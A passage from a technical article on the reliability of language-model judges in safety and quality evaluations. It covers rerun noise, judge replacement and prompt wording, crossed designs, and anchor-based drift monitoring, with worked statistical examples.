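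An earlier part of the study resembles a small temporal-rerun arm. GPT-4.1 judged the pairs with the default instructions in May and again in August, through an unpinned model name, and 20.0% of outcomes changed. That is slightly less than the 21.2% that changed between same-day runs in October. If noise in May and August was similar to October's, the three months added no detectable disagreement. The judging wasn't repeated within either month, so the comparison can't rule out a modest change.

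### Net change and flip count need separate tests

Rerun noise affects the overall unsafe rate much less than it affects individual labels. In the 500-item example, 25 labels (5%) flip between two identical passes. Each flip raises or lowers the number of unsafe labels by one, with equal probability, so the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of √25 = 5 items, or 1 percentage point. Two identical passes would therefore usually give unsafe rates within 2 points of each other.

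In general, if a share *r* of *n* labels flips between identical passes, the standard deviation of the difference in rates is

√(*r* / *n*)

Yorke found the same contrast. Between runs of the default instructions, 21.2% of outcomes changed, but the aggregate score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points on a 0 to 100 scale. Between the first two runs, the outcome changed on 105 prompts, 56 towards one model and 49 towards the other. A ranking of the two models would barely change, but a list of the prompts that one model lost would be different after every run.

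Evaluators therefore need one test for whether more labels changed than reruns explain, and another for whether the changes favour one direction. For two single passes, the second can be a binomial test, also known as McNemar's test, which treats each changed label as a coin flip. If 40 of the 60 changed labels went from safe to unsafe and 20 went the other way, the unsafe rate rose by 4 points, and chance would produce a split that uneven only about 1% of the time. If the split was 30 to 30, the unsafe rate stayed the same, but there were still 35 more changed labels than reruns explain.

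Under the binomial test, the net change has a standard deviation of √60, or 7.7 items, compared with 5 items due to rerun noise. The 5-item figure is right for a claim about these 500 responses only, but a claim about new responses of the same kind should use 7.7, because another sample would contain different items.

*When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) adds errors to a text, counts how often a judge changes its verdict on whether the text is biased, and tests the direction of the changes with a binomial test. It compares each judge with its own verdict on the clean text and claims that this removes the judge's ordinary inconsistency. That is true only if the judge always gives the same verdict on the same text. Otherwise, the verdict on the clean text could also change on a rerun, and the count of changes still includes rerun noise.

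The two tests can disagree. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, the excess was 6.7 points (4.4 to 9.1), but the aggregate score changed by only −0.49 points (−1.90 to 0.95). The new instructions changed many outcomes without favouring either model. The label-only instructions also lowered the aggregate score by 4.09 points, mainly because the judge called far more ties. About 31% of prompts became ties, and only 4% switched from one winner to the other.

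Weng and colleagues report a shift that may be real even though it is no larger than rerun noise. They added irrelevant details to the policy, such as a version number and a review date, and 5.0% of DeepSeek's verdicts changed. The judge's rerun noise on an overlapping set of items was also 5.0%, so the number of changes alone is not evidence of an effect. But nine of the ten changes were from safe to unsafe. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this lopsided would occur about 2% of the time.

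The anchor verdict could account for some of that imbalance. If an item has a 10% chance of an unsafe label on each pass, the majority of three passes is almost always "safe". Comparing that majority with a single pass then gives about four changes to "unsafe" for every change to "safe", even with no real effect. A direction test should use the same number of passes on each side.

### When a whole pass shifts

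These calculations assume that, given *p* and *q*, each label is drawn independently. The 1-point figure for the unsafe rate holds only if labels within a pass are independent of each other, and the subtraction is valid only if the passes are independent.

A shift common to all items breaks the first assumption. Suppose the state of the provider's servers makes the judge slightly stricter or more lenient for an entire pass, so that the unsafe rate moves by a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 point. The difference between two passes then has a standard deviation of √(1 + 1 + 1), or 1.7 points, instead of 1. Labelling 5,000 items instead of 500 would reduce the item-level noise to 0.3 points, but the total would still be about 1.4, because all the labels in a pass shift together. A confidence interval computed by resampling the items doesn't account for this shift, since every resample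 comes from the same passes.

The second assumption fails when passes share a shift, which can happen when both "before" passes run in one hour and both "after" passes run in another. The subtraction then removes too little noise. If each pass has its own independent shift, the expected excess is still correct, but an estimate from three or four passes can be far off.

Two runs can't show whether something shifted between them as a whole. *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type* (2026), a study of choosing which model should answer a query, ran its experiment twice and found that 221 of 4,116 results (5.37%) changed. With that many pairs, a confidence interval for the rate of change would look precise, but the study cautions that it would be valid only if no such shift occurred, which its design can't check.

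Yorke's three default runs offer a weak test for a shift in the whole run. The largest of the three gaps between runs was a 1.21-point rise in the aggregate score from the first to the second, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 2.39. Item-level noise alone would produce a largest gap of that size about one time in ten, so the rise is weaker evidence of a shift than it would be as the only comparison, even though its interval excludes zero.

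### When noise changes a ranking

Ayyagari measured how rerun noise affects a leaderboard of ten models. Four judges on Google's cloud platform compared each model's saved answers with those of a fixed reference model, ten times at temperature 0. The flip rates below are the share of pairs of passes that disagree. The last column shows how often the set of top five models on Arena-Hard differed between two passes, given as a range where exact ties made the set ambiguous.

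| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 | Top five differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% | 36–56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | – | 53% |

The flip rate is a poor guide to the stability of the ranking. Claude Haiku changed only about one verdict in 800, but the models it ranked fifth and sixth were almost tied, so those few changes swapped them. Gemini changed far more verdicts and always had the same top five. No judge moved a model from beating the reference to losing to it, or the reverse, and each judge put the same model first in all ten passes.

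A rerun can reverse the ranking of two models when the gap between them is small compared with the noise. On AlpacaEval 2, which has 805 prompts, Gemini gave Llama 4 Maverick a win rate of 39.6% and Llama 3.3 70B 39.3%. With a flip rate of 5.29%, the formula √(*r* / *n*) gives a standard deviation of about 0.8 points for the gap between two such models, if their errors are independent. A true gap of 0.3 points should then reverse in roughly 36% of passes, and it reversed in four of the ten.

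Ayyagari also splits the flip rate into the share of items that ever changed and how often passes disagreed on those items. For Gemini on Arena-Hard, 12.5% of comparisons changed at least once, and two passes disagreed on those 39.6% of the time, giving an overall flip rate of 4.95%. The maximum of 2*p*(1 − *p*) is 50%, so many of these comparisons were close to even. All four judges had similar disagreement rates on their unstable items, between 34% and 40%, but differed in how many unstable items they had. An evaluator who subtracts only the original rerun rate will therefore miss much of any change on nearly even items, where 1 − 2*p* is small.

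Caching may explain part of the 40-fold spread between the judges. Ayyagari didn't turn off stored replies, so the rates are lower bounds, and some may be further below the true rate than others. Yorke's 21.2% is still much higher than any of them. Yorke chose two nearly equal models, which produces more close calls, and combined two verdicts into each outcome. The judge's reasoning may matter most, since the label-only setups had rerun rates of 2.0% to 7.0%.

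More reruns wouldn't have made the Arena-Hard leaderboard much more precise. Gemini, as the judge, couldn't reliably separate six of the nine pairs of neighbouring models. When Ayyagari removed the judge's noise and kept only the uncertainty from having 500 prompts, the number was still six. With the prompts fixed and only the judge's noise left, the number of inseparable pairs was three. Similarly, if two tested models' unsafe rates differ by a point or two, even a perfectly repeatable judge would need more items to tell them apart.

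## What changes when the judge models are replaced

Providers retire old models, so an evaluator who tracks an unsafe rate for long enough will have to replace the judge. Even with the same prompt, the new judge will label some of the saved responses differently, which is called the judge-cohort effect. A formula can correct for this effect if the new judge is uniformly stricter, but not if it ranks the responses in a different order or can't tell them apart.

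### Which changes a formula can undo

Zhang and Yang describe a judge as a function that combines several assessments of an item into one score:

score = *g*(*w*₁*z*₁ + *w*₂*z*₂ + … + *b*)

Each *z* is one assessment, such as how specific an answer's instructions are, and each *w* is its weight. The offset *b* makes the judge stricter or more lenient on every answer, and *g* is an increasing function that turns the total into the judge's reported score. In this invented example, the old judge gives specificity a weight of 0.7 and the danger of the topic a weight of 0.3, and a score of 6 or more counts as unsafe.

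| Answer | Specificity | Danger | Old score | All scores up by 2.5 | Weights swapped | Resolution lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 6.2 | 8.7 | 3.8 | 7 |
| B | 5 | 9 | 6.2 | 8.7 | 7.8 | 7 |
| C | 2 | 8 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 | 7 |

If every score rises by 2.5, the evaluator can recover all the old labels by moving the cut-off to 8.5. If the weights change, A and B no longer have equal scores, and no formula can convert their old score of 6.2 into both 3.8 and 7.8. Zhang and Yang prove that, when the items are varied enough, one increasing function can convert all the old scores into new ones only if the new weights are the old weights multiplied by a positive constant. If every answer gets a new score of 7, the new scores carry no information about the old ones.

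Many safety judges return only a label, so there is no score to adjust, but the direction of the flips helps show how the judge changed. If a judge has only become stricter, its labels change only from safe to unsafe, apart from rerun noise, as C's does in the fifth column. With swapped weights, labels change in both directions. A becomes safe and C becomes unsafe, so the unsafe rate stays at two out of three.

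### Three open-weight judges and their successors

Zhang and Yang tested three judge replacements on 348 machine-learning research proposals that human reviewers had also rated. All six judges had fixed weights and used the same prompt at temperature 0.6. Forty-eight of the proposals served as anchors, including 12 clean ones and 12 with known flaws. The judges scored quality, so the size of the shifts doesn't carry over to safety labels, but a safety judge can fail in the same ways.

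The table reports each shift as a number of standard deviations of the scores. Kendall's tau measures how closely two sets of scores agree on the order of items, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Replacement | Shift on anchors | Shift on other proposals | Tau, old against new | Tau, two passes of old judge | Tau, two passes of new judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
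| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.76 |

Zhang and Yang tested the common belief that newer judges are harsher and found that two of the three replacement judges were not. The Gemma shift towards strictness is uncertain because its interval on the other proposals includes zero.

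Zhang and Yang classify the change with Qwen as mainly one of severity. A formula fitted on at least 40 proposals typically removed 76% to 81% of the average gap on the rest, but explained little of how the gap varied between proposals. They take this as a sign that the judge's response to individual proposals changed. But for Qwen, much of that variation is probably rerun noise. When they measured each proposal's gap twice, the two measurements correlated at only 0.25, which suggests that about three quarters of the variance was noise that no formula could have predicted.

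The evidence for reordering is much stronger for Gemma, where the same correlation was 0.81. The new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter on the proposals that human reviewers rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on those they rated highest. A uniform shift can't produce that reversal. A stretched scale could, but it wouldn't change the proposals' order, and the order differed much more between the two Gemma versions than between repeat runs of either one.

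The new Gemma was also the better judge, in that its scores had a rank correlation of 0.59 with the reviewers' soundness ratings, compared with 0.29 to 0.35 for the other five judges. An evaluator might therefore have good reason to adopt it, but might still be unable to compare its labels with last year's.

As described earlier, the new version of Mistral gave 93% of proposals the same score, yet it wrote a different rationale for each one. When Zhang and Yang asked it only to list defects, it listed more for the flawed anchors than for the clean ones, which the old version failed to do. The fault was in how it converted its assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt without changing its meaning restored part of the spread in scores. The new version also used its scale normally on 48 code-review items, so a judge that fails in one evaluation can still work in another.

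Zhang and Yang also report that switching out Mistral replaced 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. When almost all scores are tied, the tie-breaking rule determines most of that group, and picking at random would replace about 70%. Their appendix repeats the comparison on 220 proposals and subtracts the noise between runs of the same version. Its figures imply a turnover of about 34% for Mistral and 52% for Gemma, so the 59% isn't a stable measure of how much switching out Mistral changed the top group.

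### Giving both versions the same information

A newer judge might score differently from an older one because it knows more about the subject. If so, the gap should close when both receive the same facts. To test this, Zhang and Yang had a model from a different family extract facts from each proposal and attached them to the judge's prompt. Because any added text can change a judge's scores, they also attached, as a placebo, general statements about the research area that gave no information about the proposal.

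For Qwen, the gap was 0.32 standard deviations with the rubric alone, 0.24 with the real facts and 0.15 with the placebo. The placebo's irrelevant statements narrowed the gap more than the real facts did, so the improvement didn't come from the facts themselves. Across Qwen and Gemma together, the real facts narrowed the gap by only 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval that included zero. But the fact packets touched on only about 5% of the flaws that human reviewers identified, so the experiment doesn't show how decisive information would affect the gap.

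Short lists of actual defects covered 29% of those flaws. They reduced the gap for Qwen, but the planned test on both families fell just short of significance (p = 0.069). An unplanned comparison with defect lists taken from other proposals looked significant but failed to replicate on Mistral. That replication had only 33 proposals and a wide interval, so it is still unclear whether such lists help.

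Criticism that had nothing to do with the proposal also affected the old Qwen's scores more than the new one's. When Zhang and Yang attached a mismatched list to a clean proposal, the old version scored the proposal 0.95 points lower and the new version scored it 0.30 points lower.

A DeepSeek model also compared the two versions' rationales. Among proposals whose scores changed by at least a point, the two rationales made the same assessment in 46% of cases for Qwen, 19% for Gemma and 16% for Mistral. In most of the other cases, they cited different defects. No human checked these classifications, but they suggest that some replacement judges differ in their assessments as well as their scores.

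### A test before switching judges

Zhang and Yang propose running both judges on a small set of anchors, about 200 calls in all, and asking three questions in order.

| Question | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Has the new judge stopped discriminating? | Over half the scores are identical, or clean and flawed anchors differ by less than 0.30 standard deviations | Withhold the new judge |
| Has the order changed? | Tau between versions is below tau between passes of either version | Rescore the old items, or keep the old judge |
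| Has only the severity changed? | The versions disagree on more than 10% of anchors at the acceptance cut-off | Calibrate on the anchors |

Zhang and Yang chose these thresholds by convention after seeing some of the data, then froze them and tested two pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4, and the two disagreed on 12.5% of anchors at the cut-off. DeepSeek's v4-pro was 0.42 standard deviations more lenient than v4-flash, and they disagreed on 16.7%. Zhang and Yang conclude that calibration is the right action for both pairs.

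The frozen rule covered only the first and third questions, though. Applied literally, the second would have required rescoring for both GPT and Qwen. On the anchors, tau between the two GPT versions was 0.85, compared with 0.89 and 0.92 between two passes of the same version. For Qwen, tau was 0.61 between versions, compared with 0.68 and 0.70 between passes. These differences are small, so a practical test would need to check whether they exceed sampling error.

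Zhang and Yang also tested calibration for the GPT pair on 220 other proposals. Scores there shifted by 0.73 standard deviations between versions, more than estimated from the anchors, and the versions disagreed on 33% of decisions at the cut-off. Calibration may be enough for comparing average scores, but it only reduced this disagreement to 19%.

About 24 anchors were enough to diagnose the judges that worked normally, provided the set included both clean and flawed items. The anchors also have to come from the evaluation in which the judge will be used, since Mistral's collapse on proposals did not show up in code review.

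Switching to a judge from a different model family can be even more disruptive. Zhang and Yang compared 12 cross-family pairs and found that average scores differed by up to 1.6 standard deviations and tau ranged from 0.18 to 0.56.

### Whether release date matters

Evaluators could predict the effect of replacing a judge from the new judge's release date if newer judges were reliably more accurate or stricter. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) tested two kinds of upgrade, to a larger model from the same generation (Qwen3 judges with 1.7, 4, 14 and 32 billion parameters) and to a newer release from the same provider (MiniMax M2, M2.1, M2.5 and M2.7).

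The judges' answers were compared with human labels on four datasets. On LLMBar, which has 419 pairs of answers designed to mislead a judge, accuracy rose from 46.3% for the smallest Qwen3 model to 61.7% for the next size up. That step was significant both on LLMBar and on a sample of Chatbot Arena comparisons. After correction for multiple tests, no other step between neighbouring models was significant on any dataset. On PandaLM, a broader set of comparisons, the largest Qwen3 judge was slightly less accurate than the smallest (76.9% against 77.9%).

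Neighbouring MiniMax releases differed by at most 2.2 percentage points in accuracy. Yang and colleagues used McNemar's test to compare them, which detects only a net change, so the releases could still have given different verdicts on many items.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether voting improves a judge. Taking five votes from the smallest Qwen3 model raised its accuracy on LLMBar only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the model tended to repeat its mistakes. Panels of different judges also gained less than they would have if the judges' errors had been independent. Adding votes therefore does little to compensate for a bad replacement judge.

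Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, used language models to score emotional-support conversations, for example on whether a chatbot held back advice when it should. To check that their results didn't depend on one generation of judges, they compared judges released up to 17 months apart. The correlations ranged from 0.37 to 0.62, and they argue that these varied with the judges' capability rather than their release date.

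The comparison by Huang and colleagues can separate the effect of judges' capability on agreement from the effect of their release date only if the two don't rise together. Newer models are usually more capable, so agreement that rises with one tends to rise with the other. A decisive comparison needs both a recent weak judge and an old strong one.

A correlation also can't detect a change in severity. If one judge scored every conversation two points lower than another, their correlation would still be 1. Zhang and Yang's Qwen result is close to this case, with a clear shift in severity and a modest change in order. So even if Huang and colleagues are right that release date doesn't affect agreement about the order, replacing the judge could still change the unsafe rate.

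Accuracy varied substantially among the Qwen3 judges, which belong to one generation but differ widely in ability, and it hardly changed across four MiniMax releases. Both results favour capability over release date as the explanation for accuracy. Neither capability nor release date seems to predict whether a newer judge will be stricter or more lenient. The newer GPT judge was stricter and the newer Qwen judge more lenient, although both could still distinguish good proposals from flawed ones. Sunkavalli's five version changes in essay scoring also shifted severity in both directions. An evaluator can learn from the release date that the judge has changed, but has to measure the effect on the labels.

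Huang and colleagues found that scores from the same judge differed by about 0.1 points between two runs on a 10-point scale, while scores from different judges differed by about 1.4. Replacing a judge could therefore have a much larger effect than rerunning it. Part of the difference between judges came from a vague rubric. When the researchers rewrote it so that judges counted specific features, the spread among strong judges fell by 85%. The spread barely changed for a weak Qwen2.5 7B judge, which suggests that some judges aren't capable enough to benefit from clearer instructions.

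### Judges that measure different things

Two judges can also disagree because they are labelling different things. *Technical Report 148* (Kadadekar, 2026) used five judges to label 13,724 saved responses from three small models: a simple text-matching program, two general language models (Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B), and two safety models trained to detect harmful content (ShieldGemma 9B and Llama Guard 3 8B). The report is self-published, and an analysis error led its first version to conclude that a single judge was enough.

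| Pair of judges | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 and Llama 3.1 | 0.69 |
| ShieldGemma and Llama Guard 3 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 and ShieldGemma | −0.13 |
| Gemma 3 and Llama Guard 3 | −0.15 |
| Llama 3.1 and ShieldGemma | −0.19 |
| Llama 3.1 and Llama Guard 3 | −0.26 |

Under Kadadekar's protocol, one judge is sufficient if kappa is at least 0.70. The two general judges had a kappa of 0.6917, with a 95% interval from 0.682 to 0.701, so it is unclear whether they meet that threshold. Kadadekar's *Technical Report — Conclusive Synthesis, Phase 6* reports a kappa of 0.83 for the same two judges on four standard safety benchmarks. Kadadekar attributes the difference to clearer refusals, which are easier to label. The effect of replacing a judge therefore depends on the responses as well as the judges.

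A negative kappa means two judges agree less often than chance would predict. According to Kadadekar, this happens because the general judges label whether the response refused, while the specialists label whether the prompt and response together contain harm. If someone asks how to make a bomb and the model refuses, a general judge labels the item safe and a specialist labels it unsafe, and both can be right.

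If a set contained only harmful requests, a specialist that reacted to every harmful prompt would label everything unsafe, and kappa would be zero. Kappa becomes negative if the specialist also passes items that the general judge marks as unsafe. Kadadekar's set included many items where this could happen, because 44% of the set came from tests of social bias and factual accuracy. Here is an invented set of 100 items with a similar mix.

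| Item | Number | General judge | Specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful request, refused | 50 | safe | unsafe |
| Harmful request, answered | 10 | unsafe | unsafe |
| Ordinary question, good answer | 25 | safe | safe |
| Ordinary question, false or biased answer | 15 | unsafe | safe |

The judges agree on 35 of the 100 items, while chance would give 45, so kappa is (0.35 − 0.45) / (1 − 0.45), or −0.18. Each judge's labels are correct by its own standard. Replacing the general judge with the specialist would raise the unsafe rate from 25% to 60%, and no adjustment for severity would make the two rates comparable.

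Kadadekar proposed this explanation after seeing the results. The specialists also received the general judges' prompt instead of the format their developers trained them on, which may have lowered their agreement with everyone, including each other. The kappa between the two specialists was 0.21, which is weak support for the idea that they measure the same thing. Rerunning both in their own format would be a better test, and Kadadekar lists it as future work.

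### Judge model and prompt wording

Evaluators who switch judges often change the prompt at the same time, and the new wording can matter more than the new model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge, DeepSeek V3's harmful-response rate varied by 24.2 percentage points across Zhang's twelve prompts. There were four types of prompt, each with three versions meant to be equivalent. The types asked the judge either to check an answer claim by claim or to assess it as a whole, with or without an expert persona. Most of the variation came from wording within a type. DeepSeek V3's rate differed by up to 20.1 points among three versions of the same type.

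Zhang then divided the prompts among three judge models. GLM-5 found 14.2% of responses harmful on average, compared with 8.6% for MiniMax M2 and 7.9% for Sonnet. GLM-5 may be the strictest judge, or its prompts could explain the higher rate, since it received all the third versions, which had also produced the highest rates with Sonnet. Zhang describes the design as partly confounded. Averaging the published rates from the Sonnet-only experiment allows a fairer comparison on the same prompts.

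| Prompts | Sonnet | Other judge |
|---|---|---|
| Third version of every type | 17.0% | 14.2% (GLM-5) |
| First and second versions, whole answer | 11.6% | 8.6% (MiniMax M2) |
| First and second versions, claim by claim | 7.8% | – |

On matching prompts, the other two judges were about three points more lenient than Sonnet. Changing the prompt moved Sonnet's average by about nine points. Comparing only the three headline rates would have made GLM-5 look stricter than Sonnet, when it was more lenient.

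The effect of the judge prompt's wording varied widely between tested models and types of request. GPT-4.1's harmful-response rate moved by only 2.1 points across the twelve prompts. The rate for copyright requests moved by 39.6 points, while the rate for harassment requests stayed at zero. Among the tested models, DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate under every prompt, but whether GLM-5 or Sonnet ranked higher often depended on the wording.

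Keeping the old prompt isolates the effect of the new judge, but that prompt may not suit the new model, as Mistral's partial recovery after rewording shows. To change both, an evaluator can run the new judge on the same saved responses twice, first with the old prompt and then with the new one, and measure the effect of each change separately.

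## Telling judge drift from a change in the responses

Evaluators often get a new judge and new responses at the same time. Suppose last year's judge labelled 10% of last year's responses unsafe, and this year's judge labelled 16% of this year's responses unsafe. The rise could come from the tested models, the judge or both. Collecting more responses wouldn't show which, because each judge would still have labelled only one of the two sets.

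Statisticians face a related difficulty called the age-period-cohort problem. If voting varies with age, the cause could be age itself, the events of the time or the generation people belong to. Survey data alone can't fully separate the three, because a person's age equals the current year minus the year of birth. Evaluators have an easier task because a saved response doesn't change as it gets older, and a new judge can label an old response.

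### Crossing judges and responses

The solution is to have both judges label both sets. Here is an invented example that fills in the two missing rates.

| | Old judge | New judge | Judge effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old responses | 10% | 14% | +4 points |
| New responses | 11% | 16% | +5 points |
| Response effect | +1 point | +2 points | |

The new judge labels 4 points more of the old responses unsafe and 5 points more of the new ones. The new responses have an unsafe rate 1 point higher under the old judge and 2 points higher under the new one. The interaction is the difference between the two judge effects:

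(16 − 11) − (14 − 10) = 1 point

The difference between the two response effects is the same. The original rise from 10% to 16% therefore consists of 4 points from the judge, 1 point from the responses and 1 point that appears only when both change. Averaging each pair of effects instead splits the 6 points into 4.5 for the judge and 1.5 for the responses, so most of the rise comes from the judge either way.

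An interaction can arise because the new responses contain more borderline answers, which a stricter judge is more likely to call unsafe. It also depends on whether changes are measured in percentage points or as ratios. If the new judge multiplied every unsafe rate by 1.4, the old responses would go from 10% to 14% and the new ones from 11% to 15.4%. That would give an interaction of 0.4 percentage points, even though both rates rose by the same proportion.

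The design measures the judge effect more precisely than the response effect or the interaction. Suppose each set has 1,000 responses. In the old set, 50 labels change from safe to unsafe under the new judge and 10 change the other way; in the new set, the counts are 60 and 10. Because both judges labelled the same responses, the judge effect in each set has a standard error of only about 0.8 points. The response effect under the old judge compares different responses and has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so a rise of 1 point could easily be chance. The interaction has a standard error of about 1.1 points, and detecting an interaction of 1 point reliably would take nearly 10,000 responses in each set.

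### What a later rerun of the old judge adds

The table relies on the old judge staying the same. Suppose it labelled the old responses in March, and both judges did the remaining labelling in June. The difference between the old judge's 10% for the old responses and its 11% for the new ones could then come from the responses or from a change in the judge between March and June.

To find out, the evaluator reruns the old judge on the old responses in June (the temporal-rerun arm). The table shows how the total rise of 6 points splits under two possible results.

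| Old judge on old responses, June | Drift of the old judge | Switch to the new judge, on old responses | Switch to new responses, under the new judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | +4 | +2 |
| 12% | +2 | +2 | +2 |

A result of 10% rules out drift in the old judge as an explanation for the change in the overall rate on these responses. If the result is 12%, the old judge's June rates would be 12% for the old responses and 11% for the new ones. It would then rate the new responses as slightly safer, while the new judge rates them as less safe, and the interaction would be 3 points instead of 1.

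If the provider has withdrawn the old judge, the evaluator can still have the new judge label the old responses. That gives the 2-point response effect under the new judge. The other 4 points would combine the effects of drift and of replacing the judge, and the evaluator couldn't separate them.

### Anchors with human labels

A crossed design compares two dates, but a company that monitors a chatbot continuously needs a method that works as new answers arrive, and for which it need not know when its judge changed. Li proposes such a method.

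In Li's setup, a cheap judge scores every answer and a stronger judge scores a sample of them. A monitor combines the scores and raises an alarm if quality falls on any topic. The strong judge is the reference, so the monitor also raises an alarm if that judge merely becomes harsher. Li adds a second monitor that tracks only the strong judge.

1. Before monitoring starts, the evaluator sets aside anchor items with human scores and never changes either. The initial judge scores all of them.
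2. During monitoring, the current judge rescores one randomly chosen anchor at regular intervals, for example after every five new answers.
3. A program records the gap between the judge's score and the human score, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

   gap = (judge score − human score + 1) / 2

4. A sequential test compares the gaps with their average at the start. A separate sequential test watches the chatbot's quality.
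5. When either test raises an alarm, a rule decides whether to blame the judge or the chatbot.

Both tests are e-processes, which measure evidence as a gambler's bankroll. The gambler starts with $1 and, before each observation, bets that something has changed. If nothing has changed, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the bankroll ever reaches $100 is at most 1%. A bankroll of $100 is therefore strong evidence of a change, even if someone checks it after every observation.

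To test whether the judge has become harsher, each new gap multiplies the bankroll by

1 + λ × (starting average − gap)

where λ is the size of the bet, chosen from earlier observations only. Suppose the starting average is 0.50, the gap falls to 0.45 and λ is 1. Each anchor then multiplies the bankroll by 1.05, which reaches 100 after 95 anchors, or 475 new answers at one anchor per five. Real gaps vary from anchor to anchor, and λ changes as evidence accumulates. One of Li's two datasets has five scoring criteria, and each needs a bankroll for harsher scores and another for more lenient ones. With ten bankrolls and a threshold of 100, the total chance of a false alarm is at most 10%.

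The rule for deciding whether the judge or the chatbot changed uses a waiting period called the guard window. If the anchor alarm comes before the quality alarm, or within the guard window after it, the rule returns "judge". If the quality alarm comes and there is no anchor alarm by the end of the window, it returns "system", meaning the chatbot. If both the judge and the chatbot have changed, it still returns "judge", because a changed judge's labels aren't reliable evidence about the chatbot.

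The rule can wrongly attribute a change in the judge to the chatbot if the quality alarm comes first and the anchor alarm does not follow within the guard window. More anchors, more frequent rescoring and a longer window all reduce that risk.

### How often the rule blamed the right cause

Li ran simulations on two human-scored datasets, one of chatbot answers (HelpSteer2) and one of summaries (TL;DR). Each run had 1,200 items, with the change introduced at item 300. The table covers the runs in which only the judge changed, with 200 anchors and one rescoring per five items. There were 60 runs for each dataset and setting.

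| Change to the judge | Blamed on judge, HelpSteer2 | Blamed on system, HelpSteer2 | Blamed on judge, TL;DR | Blamed on system, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial drop of 0.25 in scores, window of 50 items | 60 | 0 | 55 | 5 |
| Real replacement by another Gemini model | 60 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Real switch to a stricter prompt, window of 50 items | 50 | 10 | 57 | 3 |
| Real switch to a stricter prompt, window of 300 items | 57 | 3 | 60 | 0 |

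The zeros for the model replacement are weak evidence because the quality monitor raises an alarm only when scores fall, and the replacement judge was slightly more lenient. It raised average scores by up to about 0.07, so it couldn't easily trigger a false alarm about the chatbot. The stricter prompt is a harder test because it lowered most scores and did set off the quality monitor.

When only the chatbot got worse, the method identified this in 41 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 56 of 60 TL;DR runs, and wrongly reported judge drift in two runs on each dataset. When nothing had changed, it also wrongly reported judge drift in two runs on each dataset.

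With only 50 anchors and one rescoring per 20 items, the method wrongly attributed the artificial change in the judge to the chatbot in 48 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 58 of 60 TL;DR runs. The quality monitor still reacted quickly, but the anchors now revealed the change too slowly. With the same anchor budget, the method detected the real model replacement in only four of 60 runs on each dataset, though it did not attribute the change to the chatbot in the other runs.

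Li also tested a common alternative, which repeats an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after each new observation. It raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged HelpSteer2 streams and 67% of the unchanged TL;DR streams, because each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm and a long stream involves many tests. In streams with a real change, some alarms came before the change. Two of the e-process's 60 HelpSteer2 detections probably also came too early, since its detection rate in a separate comparison of the methods is 97% rather than 100%.

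The simulations leave out rerun noise. Li treats the starting average as exact because the initial judge's scores are stored, but a single starting pass could be a little above or below the judge's true average. Over a long enough period, even a small error can trigger a false alarm. Averaging several starting passes would reduce the error.

Detecting a change in the judge doesn't require human scores. Because human scores stay fixed, any shift in the average gap between them and the judge's scores comes from the judge's scores. Comparing each new score with the judge's first score on the same anchor would probably detect a change sooner, because it removes more of the variation between anchors. Human scores are needed to tell whether the judge has become more or less accurate.

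### A judge that changed partway through a study

A judge can also change during a single round of labelling. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked 12 open-weight models the same 900 questions under each of four prompts to measure how often they invent references. A database search confirmed some of the references, and a judge with live web search labelled the other 31,980 as real, fabricated or unverifiable.

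The records had no timestamps, but the program added each judgment to the end of a file, so the row numbers preserved the order. The judge also reported how much checking it did for each label. Naboulsi found that this reported effort fell at about row 16,500 and recovered at about row 24,000, and used those rows to divide the judgments into three periods.

| Period | Judgments | No checking reported | Real | Fabricated | Unverifiable |
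|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 16,500 | 1.6% | 46.4% | 36.9% | 16.7% |
| Middle | 7,500 | 12.9% | 37.1% | 49.1% | 13.8% |
| Late | 7,980 | 1.1% | 43.2% | 49.8% | 7.1% |

The share of references labelled fabricated rose by 12 percentage points and stayed high even after the checking recovered. The mix of models, prompts and question types was almost constant, with no group's share in any period more than 1.3 percentage points from its overall share. On questions about well-known works, the share of references labelled real fell from 66% to 55% between the early and middle periods.

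The middle and late periods had nearly equal shares of "fabricated" labels, but their shares of the other labels differed. The middle period had far fewer "real" labels than the early period. The late period had only slightly fewer "real" labels than the early period and less than half its share of "unverifiable" ones. The judge may therefore have changed in two different ways, but a chart of the fabricated share alone would show only one step.

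Naboulsi then had the judge relabel 500 references, 250 from the early period and 250 from the middle one, with the same prompt files. Among the early references, the number labelled fabricated rose from 83 to 111. This 11-point increase on identical items is close to the 13-point difference between the early and late periods. Thirty-two labels changed to fabricated and four changed away from it, which is far too lopsided for rerun noise. Most of the changes were from unverifiable to fabricated, and only three of the 121 references first labelled real became fabricated.

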